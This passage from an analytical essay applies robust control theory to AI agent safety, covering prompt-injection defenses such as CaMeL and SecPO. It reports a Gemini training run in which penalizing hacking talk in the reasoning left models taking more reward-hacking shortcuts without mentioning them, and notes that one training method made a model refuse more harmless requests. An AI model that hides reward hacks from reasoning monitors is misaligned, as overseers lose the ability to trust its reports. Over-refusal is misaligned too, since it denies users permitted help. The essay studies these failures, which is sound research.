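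This prediction does not specify how much performance is lost, and the loss may be zero. It also compares the best controllers for each set, while developers have only the ones their methods find. SecPO could prepare for stronger attacks than Meta-SecAlign and still solve more ordinary tasks because Meta-SecAlign was evidently not the best possible defense against the weaker attacks.

Known structure also reduces the performance lost to a safety guarantee, because it rules out some errors and leaves a smaller set for the guarantee to cover. Endorsement in Randori works this way. Once a value is endorsed, the guarantee no longer covers tampering with it, and the agent completes more tasks.

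The danger is that the assumed structure may be wrong. *Structured Uncertainties* gives the example of an espresso machine with separate controllers for water temperature and pressure. A barista could tune them one at a time, but each affects the other, and both interact with how finely the coffee is ground, so a margin calculated for each loop alone can be misleading. Peters-Gill and colleagues make a similar point by proving that agents can each run CaMeL correctly but be unsafe together.

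Of the five predictions, this one transfers most completely, as long as one asks it only for the direction of the change.

### Suppressing one failure raises another

An accident at Google looks very much like the waterbed effect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, earns the reward without doing the task as intended, for example by writing a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers.

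Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, while features that suggest hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

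If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the signs of them, the change looks like this:

| For every 100 shortcuts at the start | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Silent | 11.2 | 45.9 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this reading, the model admitted to only about a tenth fewer shortcuts, while its use of hacking vocabulary fell much faster. A developer who monitored that vocabulary would have recorded a large improvement while the problem grew.

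This resembles the waterbed effect in that training suppressed the problem where the penalty could reach it, and the problem emerged elsewhere. A sensor fault may be a closer comparison. A feedback loop that reacts strongly to its sensor passes the sensor's error into the plant, and here the written reasoning was the sensor. Control theory normally assumes that the sensor's error does not depend on the controller, but in this run training changed the sensor itself.

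The table shows no sign of a conservation law. Bode's integral fixes the total area before anyone designs a controller, but here the silent shortcuts rise by about 35 while the others fall by about 9, so their total is not fixed. The shares of silent and mentioned shortcuts add up to 100% only by definition, which doesn't limit the number of shortcuts.

It is also unclear how much of the increase the penalty caused. In a comparable run, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant after the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. Google takes this as evidence that the pressure on the reasoning reduced such talk, which seems fair. But the result doesn't show that the pressure caused the additional shortcuts, since a model may discover more of them as training goes on.

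Nothing obvious prevents a developer from reducing silent and open shortcuts at the same time. Tests that a program can pass only by doing the task would make both useless. Human reviewers found that OpenAI's safe completions improved both helpfulness and safety, whereas SAVeR² training led a model to refuse more harmless requests.

So the prediction does not always hold, but it is still good advice. Anyone who suppresses one failure should also measure related failures, preferably with a measure that the training cannot influence. Dragan and Popa present the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

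### Changing the system can beat changing the controller

*The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (Bitmead, 2025) begins with Karl Åström's remark that "the cardinal sin in control is to believe that the plant is given." The plant sets the limits on a linear loop, so changing the plant can move them. The prediction is only that changing the plant *can* do better than a new controller, and the distillation column example is enough to prove that.

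For an agent, the plant consists of its tools, its permissions, and the accounts and files it works on. Developers can change these far more easily than Stein's colleagues could change the X-29. A bank could hold every payment to a new recipient for a day so the customer can cancel it. An email tool could save drafts and let the user send them. The agent would make as many mistakes as before, but fewer would do lasting harm.

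CaMeL is partly a change of this sort because it keeps untrusted text away from the planning model, which alone stopped nearly all the attacks in Garby and colleagues' test. SecPO also achieved strong resistance, but by changing only the model's weights. A developer can use both approaches, though nobody has compared them on the same model under the same attacks.

Changes to the system also have drawbacks that benchmarks may miss. If the agent asks for confirmation before each payment, the user has to spend time answering, and a user who gets fifty requests a day will probably stop reading them. A benchmark that counts completed tasks would measure the added safety but not the burden on the user. The prediction carries over as a reason to look for solutions outside the model, but it doesn't guarantee that they will be found there.

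### What would a real theorem need?

Researchers would first need a model of the agent's environment to turn such predictions into a theorem about agents. Recht's *Small World Models* (2026) says control engineering relies on a reasonably reliable and reasonably simple system. The model has to be rich enough to describe everything the engineer might see, yet small enough for a computer to derive a controller from it. If an agent reads the web and writes to strangers, its environment includes those strangers, who may change their behaviour once they know how the agent works.

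The theorem would also need a measurable safety property. CaMeL has one, since its interpreter can check whether a value from an untrusted source is about to reach a forbidden recipient. "Gives no harmful answers" is not yet such a property. In most experiments a second language model labels answers as harmful or harmless, and a proof based on those labels would guarantee safety only to the extent that the labels are correct. Perrier adds that a guarantee about a model's outputs must cover both the randomness in how the model samples words and the error in its weights from noisy training.

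For prompt injection, designers can define the uncertainty set as every text that an untrusted source might return, which leaves out no text. The set is much harder to define for a new kind of user, a tool whose behaviour has changed, or a habit that the model picked up in training and has not yet shown. A set built from past incidents covers only the kinds of events that have already happened. Designers can make the set larger to be safe, but the third prediction then applies.

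The last requirement is a lower bound that holds for every training method. Experiments cannot establish one, because a better method might still reduce the measured loss, as has happened repeatedly with language models.

A small example shows what a lower bound would look like. An agent receives an email from its user's landlord with new bank details for the rent. Sometimes the email is genuine. Sometimes a thief has sent it from the landlord's hijacked account, and it is identical in every respect that the agent can check. Let q be the probability that the agent pays. Since it cannot tell the two cases apart, q must be the same in both, and therefore

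share of genuine requests paid + share of fraudulent requests refused = q + (1 − q) = 1.

If thieves' emails are indistinguishable from genuine requests, an agent that pays 95% of the genuine requests also pays 95% of the fraudulent ones. This holds for every model, however capable, and every training method. Like S + T = 1, it follows from relying on one signal that mixes two things. The agent can avoid this limit by calling the landlord, because the call supplies information that was not in the email.

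It is hard to find out how often real tasks contain such pairs. If only one task in ten thousand does, the bound is true but hardly matters. A stronger model may also notice a difference that a weaker one misses, such as an odd phrase, in which case the two emails were not identical. No one has yet used this kind of argument to derive a lower bound on the loss that a benchmark like AgentDojo measures.

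### Is the analogy worth keeping?

The most serious objection is that a theorem whose premises don't hold offers only an analogy, and that this analogy could do harm. If other researchers had taken Huang and colleagues' first measurements of the safety tax for a fixed limit like Bode's integral, they might not have looked for the methods that have since removed much of that tax. People also built the environments agents work in and can change them, whereas the X-29's designers could not change the laws of aerodynamics.

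The best reply comes from *Structured Uncertainties*: "Nonlinearity seldom makes our lives easier!" Recht argues that if a robustness problem appears in simple linear cases, engineers should not just hope that it will be absent from hard nonlinear ones. This argument seems right, though limited, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who promises that safety will come with capability.

Robust control theory gives better grounds for warning that guaranteed safety can reduce performance than for estimating how much performance a learned agent would lose. Some linear plants are provably hard to control, but this doesn't show that a task like answering email is also hard. For most of what agents do today, nobody has worked out how difficult the task is on that scale.
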